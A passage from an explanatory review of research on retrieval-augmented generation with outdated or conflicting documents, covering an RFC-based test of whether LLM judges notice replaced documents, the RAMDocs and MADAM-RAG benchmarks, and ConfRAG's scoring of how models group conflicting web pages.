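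Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, use intervals to rank search results rather than to exclude them. If a question is about date *q* and a rule applied from *s* to *e*, the main part of their time score is a distance:

- 0, if *q* is between *s* and *e*
- the number of days from *q* to the nearer of *s* and *e*, otherwise

For the trip in June 2025, the second policy has a distance of 0 days, the first 106 days, and the third 443 days. Using this distance tolerates small errors in the dates, but it also treats a rule that expired yesterday as nearly valid, even though legally it is not.

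Nam and colleagues tested their own method on 12,000 synthetic questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. They scored rankings from 0 to 1, with more credit for placing the right documents near the top. Their method raised the score for keyword search from 0.21 to 0.28. Strictly excluding documents with the wrong dates lowered it to 0.17, perhaps because a single missing or misread date can remove the right document. Even with perfect information about dates, the score was only 0.33, so most of the difficulty in this test had other causes.

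The answers to some of their questions also depend on more than a date. In one example, a university changed its graduation rules, but students who had enrolled before 2021 could still follow the old ones. Two students asking on the same day could therefore need different versions. A single interval for the whole document can't represent that, so the system also has to record whom each rule covers.

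## The RFC test: whether automatic judges notice a replaced document

The judge in the ContextNest test was given the current facts. Without them, an LLM judge has to determine whether a cited document is still in force. If it can't, it will mark outdated answers as correct, because the old document usually supports everything in them.

Such errors can be very common. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of Ahmed and colleagues' questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, argue that a judge may have a similar weakness and accept the wrong year's tax rate because it matches the judge's memory. They therefore grade answers with a program that looks for the right article number and figure, but they did not test whether LLM judges make this mistake.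 In November 2026, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a replaced document.

### Replaced or only updated

The experiment uses Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel and Reynolds, 1997) distinguishes two ways a new RFC can change an old one. The new RFC "obsoletes" the old one if it replaces it and makes sense alone. It "updates" the old one if it only adds to it, so readers still need both. (A later RFC has since replaced these instructions.) The publisher's index records both relations, so the researchers didn't need people to label the documents.

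Shah and colleagues drew 48 replacements at random from the simplest cases, in which exactly one current RFC had replaced the old one. One question is which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of 1 October 2026. RFC 6312 appeared under that title in July 2011, but RFC 6342 replaced it a month later with the same title and abstract. For each replacement, the researchers wrote four kinds of answer, only one of which is wrong.

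| Answer | What it cites | Correct verdict | Bad habit it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, for a date after its replacement | Flag | Passing everything |
| Control | The new RFC, for the same date | Pass | Flagging everything |
| Date control | The old RFC, for a date before its replacement | Pass | Flagging old documents without comparing dates |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one only updates | Pass | Flagging any document that has a newer one beside it |

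The fault and the date control differ only in the date, so a judge that checks dates should give them different verdicts. Many judges fail to change their verdicts when they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that didn't affect the right answer, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that did.

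In a pilot of the RFC test, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The controls showed that it was flagging old documents whatever the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to five.

A fault counts as caught only if the judge says that a newer document has replaced the cited one. Claude, Gemini and Gemma objected to about two in five of the correct answers used as controls, but never because the cited RFC was out of date. Counting every objection would have made these judges look much worse at checking dates than they were.

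### Complete and incomplete records

The judges received the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement from the abstracts, so the judges had to infer it. In most versions of the test, the prompt also contained a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents replaced others and when.

With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three judges caught all 48. The record also reduced false alarms on decoys from between six and nine per judge to four for Claude and none for the others. But a simple program that looked up each RFC in the record would have caught every fault with no false alarms, so we can learn little about the judges from these scores.

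The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record. For the 24 affected faults, the prompt now listed the old RFC as "in force", although the judges could still read both texts. The table shows how many of these faults each judge caught. The last three columns use the same incomplete record but present it differently.

| Judge | Texts only | Listed as "in force" | Listed as "no replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
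|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding the "in force" line did not help any judge catch a fault it had missed when given only the texts. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection, so a person reading its report would have had nothing to follow up.

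Every judge again caught fewer faults when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, although 12 of the 24 affected faults were the same as before. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The size of the drop depends heavily on which replacements are missing. In the pilot, which removed a different set, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught before the removal. The drop is convincing, but the test is too small to rank the judges.

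Judges can catch fewer faults with an incomplete record than with no record. Gemini caught 43 of the 48 faults from the texts alone but 25 with half the record missing, and the other three judges also did worse. If the rates in this test held elsewhere, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would need a record of about 90% of replacements to catch as many faults as they do without one, and Claude and Gemma would need about 65%.

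### Why a gap can silence a judge

The true wording "no replacement recorded" restored few of the catches that the judges lost with the false wording "in force", so the falsehood seems to explain little of the loss.

Shah and colleagues suggest other explanations. The judges may reasonably have relied on the line because the prompt labelled it an "amendment record lookup" with no hint of gaps. The line was also short, clear and close to the instructions, whereas the judges had to infer the replacement from two abstracts. Or they may have treated the line as part of the question rather than as evidence to check.

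The results best fit the explanation about trust. Calling the line unverified, or warning that the record was incomplete, left the line just as short and prominent, but Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because it had only eight catches to regain. Gemma recovered few with either change.

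False alarms returned along with the correct detections. GPT-5.5 had flagged no decoys when it relied on the record, but it flagged 10 of 48 with the unverified note and 8 with the warning. The researchers think the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of checking them against the record. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a judge told that the record has gaps has good reason to rely less on every "in force" line, including the correct ones.

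Warnings don't always help in other experiments. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed judges a random low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation of the same text. Seven of eight judges gave lower ratings as a result, by up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Telling a judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect. The warning in the RFC test may have worked better because it described a specific flaw and the judges could check the texts for it.

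Reassurance also seems especially likely to stop a model from checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code with the help of notes from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but false notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. An "in force" line is similarly reassuring, since it gives a judge no reason to look for a replacement.

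### A code for reporting conflicts

The judges had to choose their objections from a fixed list, which had no option for a record that disagreed with the texts. Shah and colleagues later added this option and repeated the test with the "in force" line. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 affected faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

Gemini had therefore detected many of the conflicts but had no way to report them. Similarly, GPT-5.2 named both singers more often once it was allowed to answer with more than a name. Gemini still didn't conclude that a newer RFC had replaced the old one, and it caught none of the 24 faults under the strict scoring rule. But if a person reviewed every flagged answer, those 14 reports would be almost as useful as catches. Gemini used the option on only one of the 144 correct answers, so it would have wasted little of the reviewer's time.

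The other judges' silence is harder to explain. Claude caught 13 faults in this version, up from 9, without using the new option. The researchers had not planned a statistical test for this part of the experiment, and a difference of four could be due to chance.

### Updates mistaken for replacements

With only the texts, each judge flagged six to nine of the 48 decoys, wrongly treating an update as a replacement. In every such case, the two RFCs had nearly identical titles. The judges also relied on titles when they answered correctly. Each caught 29 to 33 of the 33 faults in which the new RFC kept the old title. Of the 15 in which the title changed, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2.

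Abstracts may have helped the judges too. A replacement usually repeats much of the old abstract, while an update rarely does. Shah and colleagues matched the decoys to the faults by title and date but not by abstract, so a judge could have told most decoys from faults by how much text the two documents shared. Shared text is often a sensible clue for RFCs, but relying on it isn't the same as checking whether one document replaced the other.

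Some of the false alarms are defensible. RFC 8210 describes a new version of the protocol in RFC 6810, but the index lists it as an update, and all four judges flagged the older document. Someone who asks which document specifies the protocol may well want the new version. In the draft proposal *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2026) point out that some groups use "updates" for essential corrections and others for optional extras. An update never makes the older RFC invalid, but it may make that RFC a poor answer. So even a publisher's own labels can be disputed, as can the labels in tests of conflict detection.

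### Beyond internet standards

RFCs make this test unusually easy. They have an exact index, and the test uses only replacements of whole documents, where the old and new versions often look alike. A contract amendment may change one clause and look nothing like the original contract. The judges did worst when titles differed, so they would probably miss more replacements in a collection with such amendments, even without a misleading record.

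Tax law poses the opposite difficulty. Cymbler and colleagues note that successive versions of a French tax article keep the same number and may differ only in a rate or threshold. An automatic judge would easily see that two versions are related, but would need their dates to tell which one applied.

Real records are also often missing the newest changes, whereas Shah and colleagues removed replacements at random. The National Archives, which publishes British legislation online, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it typically takes four to eight weeks to list a new law's effects on older ones. It aims to update the text within three months of a change taking effect. As of June 2026, it had brought only some of the older secondary legislation up to date. A judge's memory is also least likely to include the newest changes, so the judge can't rely on it to fill these gaps.

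The researchers first tried the test on 111 Indian documents about rooftop solar power, which showed how hard the test is without a good index. They had an AI system extract the amendment record and write the answer key. Human checkers disagreed with the key on 18 of 60 cases and accepted only 23 of 40 supposedly correct answers. Five of 34 randomly chosen links in the record were not changes, so a real record can contain false replacements as well as gaps. The researchers rightly base none of their main findings on this material.

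The RFC results come from four judges, each of which answered each prompt only once. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026. The drop occurred in models from three developers, so it is probably not specific to one company's training. Its size for a newer judge or a different collection is unknown.

### Testing and using a judge

An evaluator who plans to use a judge with an amendment record should first remove some known replacements from the record and check whether the judge still catches them, because a test with the complete record would mostly measure the record rather than the judge. The test should include date controls and updates, and it should require the judge to give a reason for each objection. Shah and colleagues have released their code, which needs about 1,200 model calls per judge.

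The judge also needs to see the newer document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge the source material behind an answer raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points. But that material isn't enough when the source is out of date. In the RFC pilot, Claude's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate on date controls was 25 points when it saw only the cited document and 71 when it also saw the newer one.

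It may be best to keep the record out of the judge's prompt. A program can look up the cited document while the judge reads only the texts, and the evaluator can flag any answer that fails either check. The table compares this approach with the others when half the record is missing. Each cell gives the number of faults caught, then the number of decoys wrongly flagged, both out of 48. The last column combines the published counts because the researchers did not test this arrangement.

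| Judge | Texts only | Incomplete record in the prompt | Incomplete record with a warning | Separate lookup and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 / 6 | 25 / 0 | 46 / 6 | 47 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 8 | 33 / 0 | 47 / 8 | 47 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 9 | 33 / 4 | 41 / 7 | 41 / 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 / 6 | 23 / 0 | 29 / 1 | 37 / 6 |

Separating the two works about as well as a warning for the three larger judges and better for Gemma, on which the warning had little effect. Liu and Gao also found that separation helped. One model's accuracy under false reassurances rose by 12 percentage points when it checked each of the tool's claims in a separate call, though a second model gained less. The lookup should also be able to return "unknown". *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, includes a program that does this when it can't determine whether documents were current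 on the date of a decision.

Separate checks also raise more false alarms, which matter most when replaced documents are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers cite a replaced document and the other 90 cite documents that have been updated but not replaced. At GPT-5.5's rates, separate checks would catch about 10 outdated answers and wrongly flag 15 good ones. If the record also lists updates, as the RFC index does, a program could clear many of those 15 without a person reading them.

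## RAMDocs: several valid answers mixed with false ones

Each question in the RFC test involved one old document and one new one. A real search can return several kinds of disagreement at once, and the right way to handle one kind may be wrong for another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset to test such mixtures. Its 500 questions are about names shared by several people, places or things, so a question can have more than one valid answer. The documents may also contain false answers, which the model should leave out.

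### Choosing and altering the documents

The questions come from AmbigDocs. For each question, Wang and colleagues randomly kept one to three valid answers and searched the web for passages of up to 100 words that contained them. Each valid answer has one to three documents, so one answer may have three times as many as another. The researchers then added up to two false documents and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality.

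| Per question | Average |
|---|---|
| Valid answers | 2.20 |
| Documents supporting a valid answer | 3.84 |
| False documents | 0.61 |
| Irrelevant or low-quality documents | 1.08 |
| All documents | 5.53 |

Each false document in RAMDocs is a retrieved passage with a plausible wrong answer inserted by entity substitution, the method Longpre and colleagues used. In RAMDocs, the altered passage conflicts with unaltered passages as well as with the model's memory. The average is 0.61 false documents per question, so at least 39% of the questions have none.

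### The two Michael Jordans

The prompt includes a worked example that asks in which year Michael Jordan was born. It supplies four documents:

- Document 1 says that the basketball player was born on 17 February 1963 and played professionally between 1984 and 2003.
- Document 2 says that a computer scientist of the same name was born on 25 February 1956.
- Document 3 is false and says that the basketball player was born on 17 February 1998.
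- Document 4 describes the player's college title in 1982 and his move to the Chicago Bulls in 1984, but gives no birth year.

A model passes only if it lists every valid answer and no planted false one. "1963 and 1956" passes. "1963" fails because it leaves out the scientist's year, and "1963, 1956 and 1998" fails because it includes the false year. Wang and colleagues argue that including a falsehood can do more harm than omitting a valid answer, but their rule penalises both equally.

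The model gives its list first and then an explanation. In the worked example, the explanation mentions 1998 to reject it, so the scoring presumably covers only the list.

### A debate with one agent per document

The researchers also propose a method called MADAM-RAG, in which copies of one language model debate the answer:

1. Each copy, or agent, reads a single document and answers the question from it, with an explanation. In the Jordan example, the four agents answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown".
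2. An aggregator, which is another call to a language model, reads the agents' answers and explanations but not the documents. It lists the answers it considers correct and explains why.
3. Each agent rereads its own document together with the aggregator's summary, then keeps or changes its answer.
4. The aggregator writes a new summary. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

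Reading each document separately protects valid answers that have little support. Several pages about the basketball player can't crowd out the one page about the scientist, because that page has its own agent. But no agent can compare two documents directly, and three rounds with six documents take 21 model calls instead of one. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) left this method out of a comparison of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because the method's debates use models with at least 70 billion parameters.

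### Small gains and low scores

Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with having the model answer from memory, having it read all the documents in one prompt, and an earlier method called Astute RAG. In Astute RAG, the model writes passages from memory, groups them and the retrieved documents by whether they agree, and answers from the group it finds most reliable. The table gives the percentage of questions each method passed on RAMDocs and on samples from two older datasets.

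| Model | Method | RAMDocs | AmbigDocs | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 5.8 | 4.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One prompt | 32.6 | 54.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Astute RAG | 31.8 | 46.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 34.4 | 58.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No documents | 4.2 | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | One prompt | 20.6 | 41.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Astute RAG | 20.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
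| Qwen 2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 26.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 2.5 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One prompt | 25.0 | 51.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 13.0 | 15.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 28.0 | 63.0 | 38.5 |

The debate raised Llama's RAMDocs score from 32.6% to 34.4%, a gain of nine questions out of 500 that could easily be chance. Qwen's gain of 29 questions is more convincing. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

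Listing every valid answer is evidently hard even without false documents, as the AmbigDocs scores also suggest. At least 39% of the questions had no false document, but Llama scored 34.4% overall, so it must have failed some of these even if it also failed every question that had one.

Part of the evidence for the debate comes from tests that removed one component at a time. On FaithEval, Llama scored 19 points higher with the aggregator than without it, and 5.3 points higher after three rounds than after one. The first comparison strongly favours the aggregator, because without it the researchers simply joined the agents' answers together, so a false answer stayed in whenever one agent still gave it. They did not test a single model that reread all the documents several times, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain.

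### How many documents support an answer

Two controlled tests with Llama 3.3 70B, each on 200 questions with two valid answers, varied the number of documents behind an answer.

The first test had no false or irrelevant documents. One valid answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the score with a single prompt fell by up to 8 points, probably because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score fell less.

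In the second test, each valid answer had one document, and the researchers added one to three documents that supported a false answer. The scores for the single prompt and for Astute RAG each fell by 46 points. MADAM-RAG also got worse but stayed ahead of the other two methods. (The paper gives these drops as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.)

In the first test, choosing the answer that more documents support is a mistake, because the two answers are about different people or things and both are right. The second test is less fair to the model. If three documents give the basketball player's birth year as 1998 and one gives 1963, a reader with no other information would sensibly believe the three. The 46-point drop therefore reflects both poor reasoning and reasonable responses to misleading evidence. Misinformation is also unusually common in these documents, since Cattan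 and colleagues found it behind only five of their own 458 questions.

Three documents deserve more weight than one only if they are independent. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models account for this, using contentious yes-or-no questions and passages from web pages. On 200 questions, each of four models received up to ten documents that all opposed the answer the model had given from memory. The documents were either passages from different pages or versions of one passage that a GPT-4o model had reworded.

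| Model | Changed its answer, different pages | Changed its answer, one page reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading the rewordings than after reading different pages, although the rewordings added no new evidence. Different pages persuaded Llama more when it read only one or two documents, but the rewordings became more persuasive as the number of documents grew. Some of the gap may come from style, because a language model wrote the rewordings and the other passages were raw web text. An automatic judge had rated about three-quarters of the dataset's passages as weak evidence.

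The effect was smaller when the prompt began with one document on each side. In that case, Llama gave more weight to different pages than to rewordings, though smaller models sometimes still did the opposite. Removing near-duplicates before the model reads the documents would help against copied claims, but not against a falsehood planted in several unrelated pages.

### What could expose a false document

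To answer the Jordan question from the documents, a model has to sort them by person and then check whether the documents about each person agree. This shows that 1956 and 1963 are compatible and that 1963 and 1998 conflict, but not which of the basketball player's two birth years is false.

Someone born in 1998 could not have won a college title in 1982 or played professionally from 1984. These dates are the best evidence against the false birth year, but the explanation in the worked example doesn't use them. It rejects 1998 only because document 1 gives 1963, and it describes document 4, which mentions the college title, as providing nothing useful. The example therefore shows the model which answer to give but not how to find it.

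MADAM-RAG can easily lose such a clue, because the aggregator receives the college title only if document 4's agent mentions it. In the aggregator's worked example, the agent does mention it, but the explanation again does not use it.

Many swaps leave no such clue. For example, a false birthplace may fit everything else in the documents. The model's memory can help with famous people, but then the test measures memory as well as reading. The documents in the worked example also have no publisher or publication date, so a model shown only such text can't judge them by their source.

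Constructing the documents more carefully can make the problem worse. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to check that each planted document gives a specific, credible wrong answer without labelling it as false. The correct document must support the right answer. Neither check requires evidence that would let a reader tell which document is correct.

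Suppose one unlabelled passage says that the imaginary Orrin Museum opened in 1931 and another says 1913. A careful person would give both years and say that the sources disagree. That reply would get full marks on WikiContradict but fail on RAMDocs, where a lucky guess of 1931 would pass. Reporting the conflict is better here because nothing in the documents supports choosing one year over the other. In the Jordan example, it would be worse because presenting 1998 as a serious possibility would mislead the reader. A fairer answer key would record whether the other documents rule out each planted answer, and accept a report of the conflict when those documents don't.

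### FaithEval under two opposite rules

The FaithEval column in the main table has the same problem, because Wang and colleagues changed what counts as correct. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways supplied text can be unreliable. For the "inconsistent" subset, GPT-4o rewrote a passage to support a different answer, and the prompt contained both versions. Three crowd workers checked each question, and a majority vote decided which to keep. This left 1,500 questions, 150 from each of ten existing datasets.

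Wang and colleagues used 1,000 of these questions but treated the original answer as the only correct one.

| | Original scoring | Scoring in the RAMDocs study |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reply "conflict" if the text has conflicting information or several answers | List all correct answers, or reply "unknown" if there are none |
| What passes | "Conflict" | The original answer without the fabricated one |
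| GPT-4o-mini's score with both passages in one prompt | 57.0% | 21.0% |

"Conflict" is the only right answer under the first rule and a wrong answer under the second. The two GPT-4o-mini scores therefore measure opposite behaviour, so the difference doesn't show that the model did worse in the later study.

The second rule makes sense for some questions, such as the tiger's name in *Life of Pi*, which a model may know. But Ming and colleagues say that most of the questions can't be answered without a particular passage. One asks who purchased "the remaining 4 packages available to broadcasters". Its two passages are nearly identical, and neither shows which buyer is genuine, so reporting the conflict is the better answer. A model might still choose the original buyer because it saw the source dataset in training, a possibility Ming and colleagues raise.

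Choosing one of the two passages at random would score close to 50% under the second rule. Only one of the 12 FaithEval results in the main table is higher, Qwen's 57.7% with MADAM-RAG. Some of MADAM-RAG's gains could therefore come from giving one answer instead of two, without any improvement in spotting the false one.

The original rule has a different weakness, because the prompt tells the model exactly what to say. GPT-4o scored 93.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94.4%, which shows that they could report a conflict on request but doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. A model that always replied "conflict" would score 100%. When Ming and colleagues gave the same instruction with passages that had no conflict, Claude's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new model, still uses the original rule and argues that spotting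 contradictions matters in legal work.

### Later work with RAMDocs and planted answers

Entity swaps remained a common way to create conflicts in 2026. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) uses them, along with negated and adversarial documents, to test whether systems decline to answer when they should. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also tests its method on natural conflicts from QACC. On 100 questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer 59% of the time with the new method, 56% with the best competing method and 48% with ordinary RAG. A lead of three questions is too small to mean much, but testing on natural conflicts can show whether a method works only on planted text.

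Two projects from 2026 reuse RAMDocs for different tasks, so their results are not comparable with the 32.6% and 34.4% above. Kang and colleagues based their 300 Chinese and English test items on 54 RAMDocs records. They want a system both to recognise disagreement and to keep the answers the evidence supports, which is closer to WikiContradict's rule.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, split RAMDocs documents into sets of 30 claims and asked models to keep as many claims as possible without any contradiction. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in one step, it was right to keep 98% of the claims it kept, but it discarded 42% of the claims it should have kept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discarded 19%. The models could often tell that something was wrong without working out which claims were responsible.

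The researchers' own method has the model find a small group of claims that can't all be true, remove as few as possible to resolve the conflict, and check again. This cut Haiku's loss of good claims to 19% and Sonnet's to 15%, but both models also kept more of the claims they should have removed. Sonnet's overall score fell from 0.88 to 0.87 out of 1.

He and colleagues warn that a consistent set of claims is not necessarily true, and that removing claims can suppress minority evidence. In the test with three false documents, choosing the largest consistent set would keep the three that give 1998 as the birth year of Jordan the basketball player and discard the one that gives 1963.

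## ConfRAG: sorting web pages by the answer they support

On RAMDocs, a model had to list the valid answers and leave out the planted ones. ConfRAG tests whether it can also show which sources support which answer. Yuan, Kong and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,814 questions and 17,372 real web pages, almost ten per question (*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, 2026). The pages average 2,025 words and range from government sites to blogs and forums. For each question, the model sorts the pages into groups by the answer they support, states each group's answer and lists the reasons the pages give for it.

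One question is whether to avoid dairy products during a cold. In a sample output, the first group has four pages, including one from the Mayo Clinic, and the answer for that group is that there is no evidence that dairy increases mucus. The second group has one page, from Switch4Good, an organization that campaigns against dairy, and the answer there is that dairy may worsen congestion in some people.

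To save money, Yuan and colleagues gave each model only five of a question's pages, chosen at random. They also told it how many groups to make. Without that number, a model could put every page in one group, or each page in its own, and still follow the instructions. But an instruction to make two groups reveals that the pages disagree, so ConfRAG tests how well models organise a disagreement, not whether they can detect it.

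### Choosing the questions and building the groups

Some questions came from ELI5, Natural Questions and Yahoo Questions, which are collections of questions that people had asked online. The researchers prompted a language model to write others on subjects where people are often misinformed or sources disagree. They also used a model to filter the questions, keeping those likely to get conflicting answers online.

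A language model then extracted an answer and reasons from each page. A further prompt had a model merge matching answers into groups, mark whether any groups contradicted each other, and write keywords for recognising each answer and reason. Human annotators checked the data, with a kappa of 0.642. That is close to QACC's 0.615, so the reference groups probably contain a fair amount of noise too. Each question has between two and eight groups, usually two or three.

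Yuan and colleagues found contradictions in 1,037 questions, or 57.2%. In the other questions, the groups differ in reasoning or emphasis but may be compatible. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) cites the 57% as the share of web queries that retrieve contradictory text, but it can't be the rate for web queries in general, because Yuan and colleagues selected the questions for controversy.

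They also dropped pages that supported several sides, since each page had to fit into one group. Such pages often explain how far two positions conflict, so removing them can make the remaining pages look more divided. A score that checks individual claims could include them. On ordinary factual questions, Liu and colleagues found conflicting search results only about 25% of the time.

### Scoring the groups

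The grouping score is normalized mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain mutual information as the information that one grouping saves when someone has to describe the other. If *U* is the reference grouping and *V* is the model's, then:

NMI = 2 × I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V))

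H is the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen page belongs to. I is how much knowing the model's group for a page reduces the uncertainty about its reference group.

Suppose pages A, B and C say that milk does not increase mucus, while D and E say that it does. The model groups A with B but puts C with D and E.

1. Before looking at the model's groups, the uncertainty about a page's reference group is 0.971 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.)
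2. The model's first group, A and B, contains only one side, so it leaves no uncertainty. The second mixes one page from one side with two from the other, which leaves 0.918 bits. Three of the five pages are in that group, so the average uncertainty left is 3/5 × 0.918, or 0.551 bits.
3. The model's groups therefore save 0.971 − 0.551 = 0.420 bits.
4. Both groupings split the pages three and two, so each has an H of 0.971. The score is 2 × 0.420 / (0.971 + 0.971), or 0.43.

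Misplacing one page out of five therefore lowers the score by more than half. If the model had swapped C and D, it would have scored 0.02.

### Scoring the answers and reasons

The other two scores rely on keywords. An answer counts as a match if it contains any keyword on the reference answer's list, and each answer can match only one reference answer. The score for answer coverage is:

number of matches / √(answers given × reference answers)

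A model that gives the requested number of answers therefore scores the share of reference answers it matches. If it matches one of two, it scores 0.5.

Reason coverage applies the same method to the reasons behind each matched answer. If an answer doesn't match, its reasons score zero, however good they are. Giving more reasons than the reference also lowers the score. In the dairy example, the first group has one reason for each of its four pages, but reference groups have at most three reasons, so even with three matches the group could score at most 3/√(4 × 3), or 0.87.

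### Models and volunteers

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. For comparison, five volunteers followed the same instructions to sort pages for 150 of the questions, with five pages per question. They spent five to ten minutes on each page. The table shows four of the seven models. The last column is an estimate of the grouping score on valid outputs alone.

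| | Grouping (NMI) | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings | Grouping, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 48.9% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 42.8% | 0.38 |
| Volunteers | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% | 0.69 |

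GPT-4.1 grouped the pages better when the answers contradicted each other (0.51) than when they did not (0.40). Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because opposing views are easier to separate. The reference groups may also be more arbitrary when the answers are compatible, because sensible readers could disagree about how to group answers that differ in emphasis.

### Invalid groupings

A grouping is invalid if it puts a page in two groups, leaves one out or includes a page that does not exist. The caption of the paper's main results table says that the scores cover only valid outputs, but the rest of the paper is consistent with scoring invalid groupings as zero.

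The scores for questions with four groups show that invalid groupings counted as zero. When five pages fall into four groups, only one group has two pages. A model that pairs the wrong two still scores 0.79, which is the lowest score a valid sorting into four groups can get. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.44 on these questions, and 48% of its groupings were invalid, so the invalid ones must have pulled the average down.

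On that basis, dividing a model's score by its share of valid groupings gives the estimates in the table's last column. GPT-4.1's gap with the volunteers shrinks from 0.225 to about 0.08, and Claude's from 0.232 to 0.15. Invalid groupings therefore seem to account for nearly two-thirds of GPT-4.1's gap, although Yuan and colleagues argue that following the format was not the main obstacle, since the best models usually managed it. This estimate depends on the model sorting the questions with invalid groupings about as well as the rest, and it may be too generous if those questions were harder.

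An invalid grouping is a real fault, but it may be easy to prevent. If the prompt asked for one group number beside each page, the model couldn't put a page in two groups.

### Random sorting

A grouping can also score well on NMI by luck. scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, a guide to the Python library's scoring functions, shows that random groupings can score well above zero when there are many groups relative to the number of items. The effect is large with only five pages. The table compares GPT-4.1 and the volunteers with the average score across all valid ways of sorting five pages into the right number of groups.

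| Number of groups | Random sorting | GPT-4.1, published | GPT-4.1, valid outputs only (estimate) | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The volunteers' scores rise with the number of groups, but the score for random sorting rises more. Yuan and colleagues attribute the volunteers' rise to valid formatting, which explains why the volunteers' scores did not fall as the models' did. The rise is not evidence that people sort pages better when there are more answers. With four groups, the volunteers scored only slightly above chance.

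Llama 3.1 8B's valid groupings appear to be little better than random (about 0.29 with two groups and 0.61 with three). An adjusted version of the measure, which subtracts the average for random groupings, would have made this obvious.

### What the keywords miss

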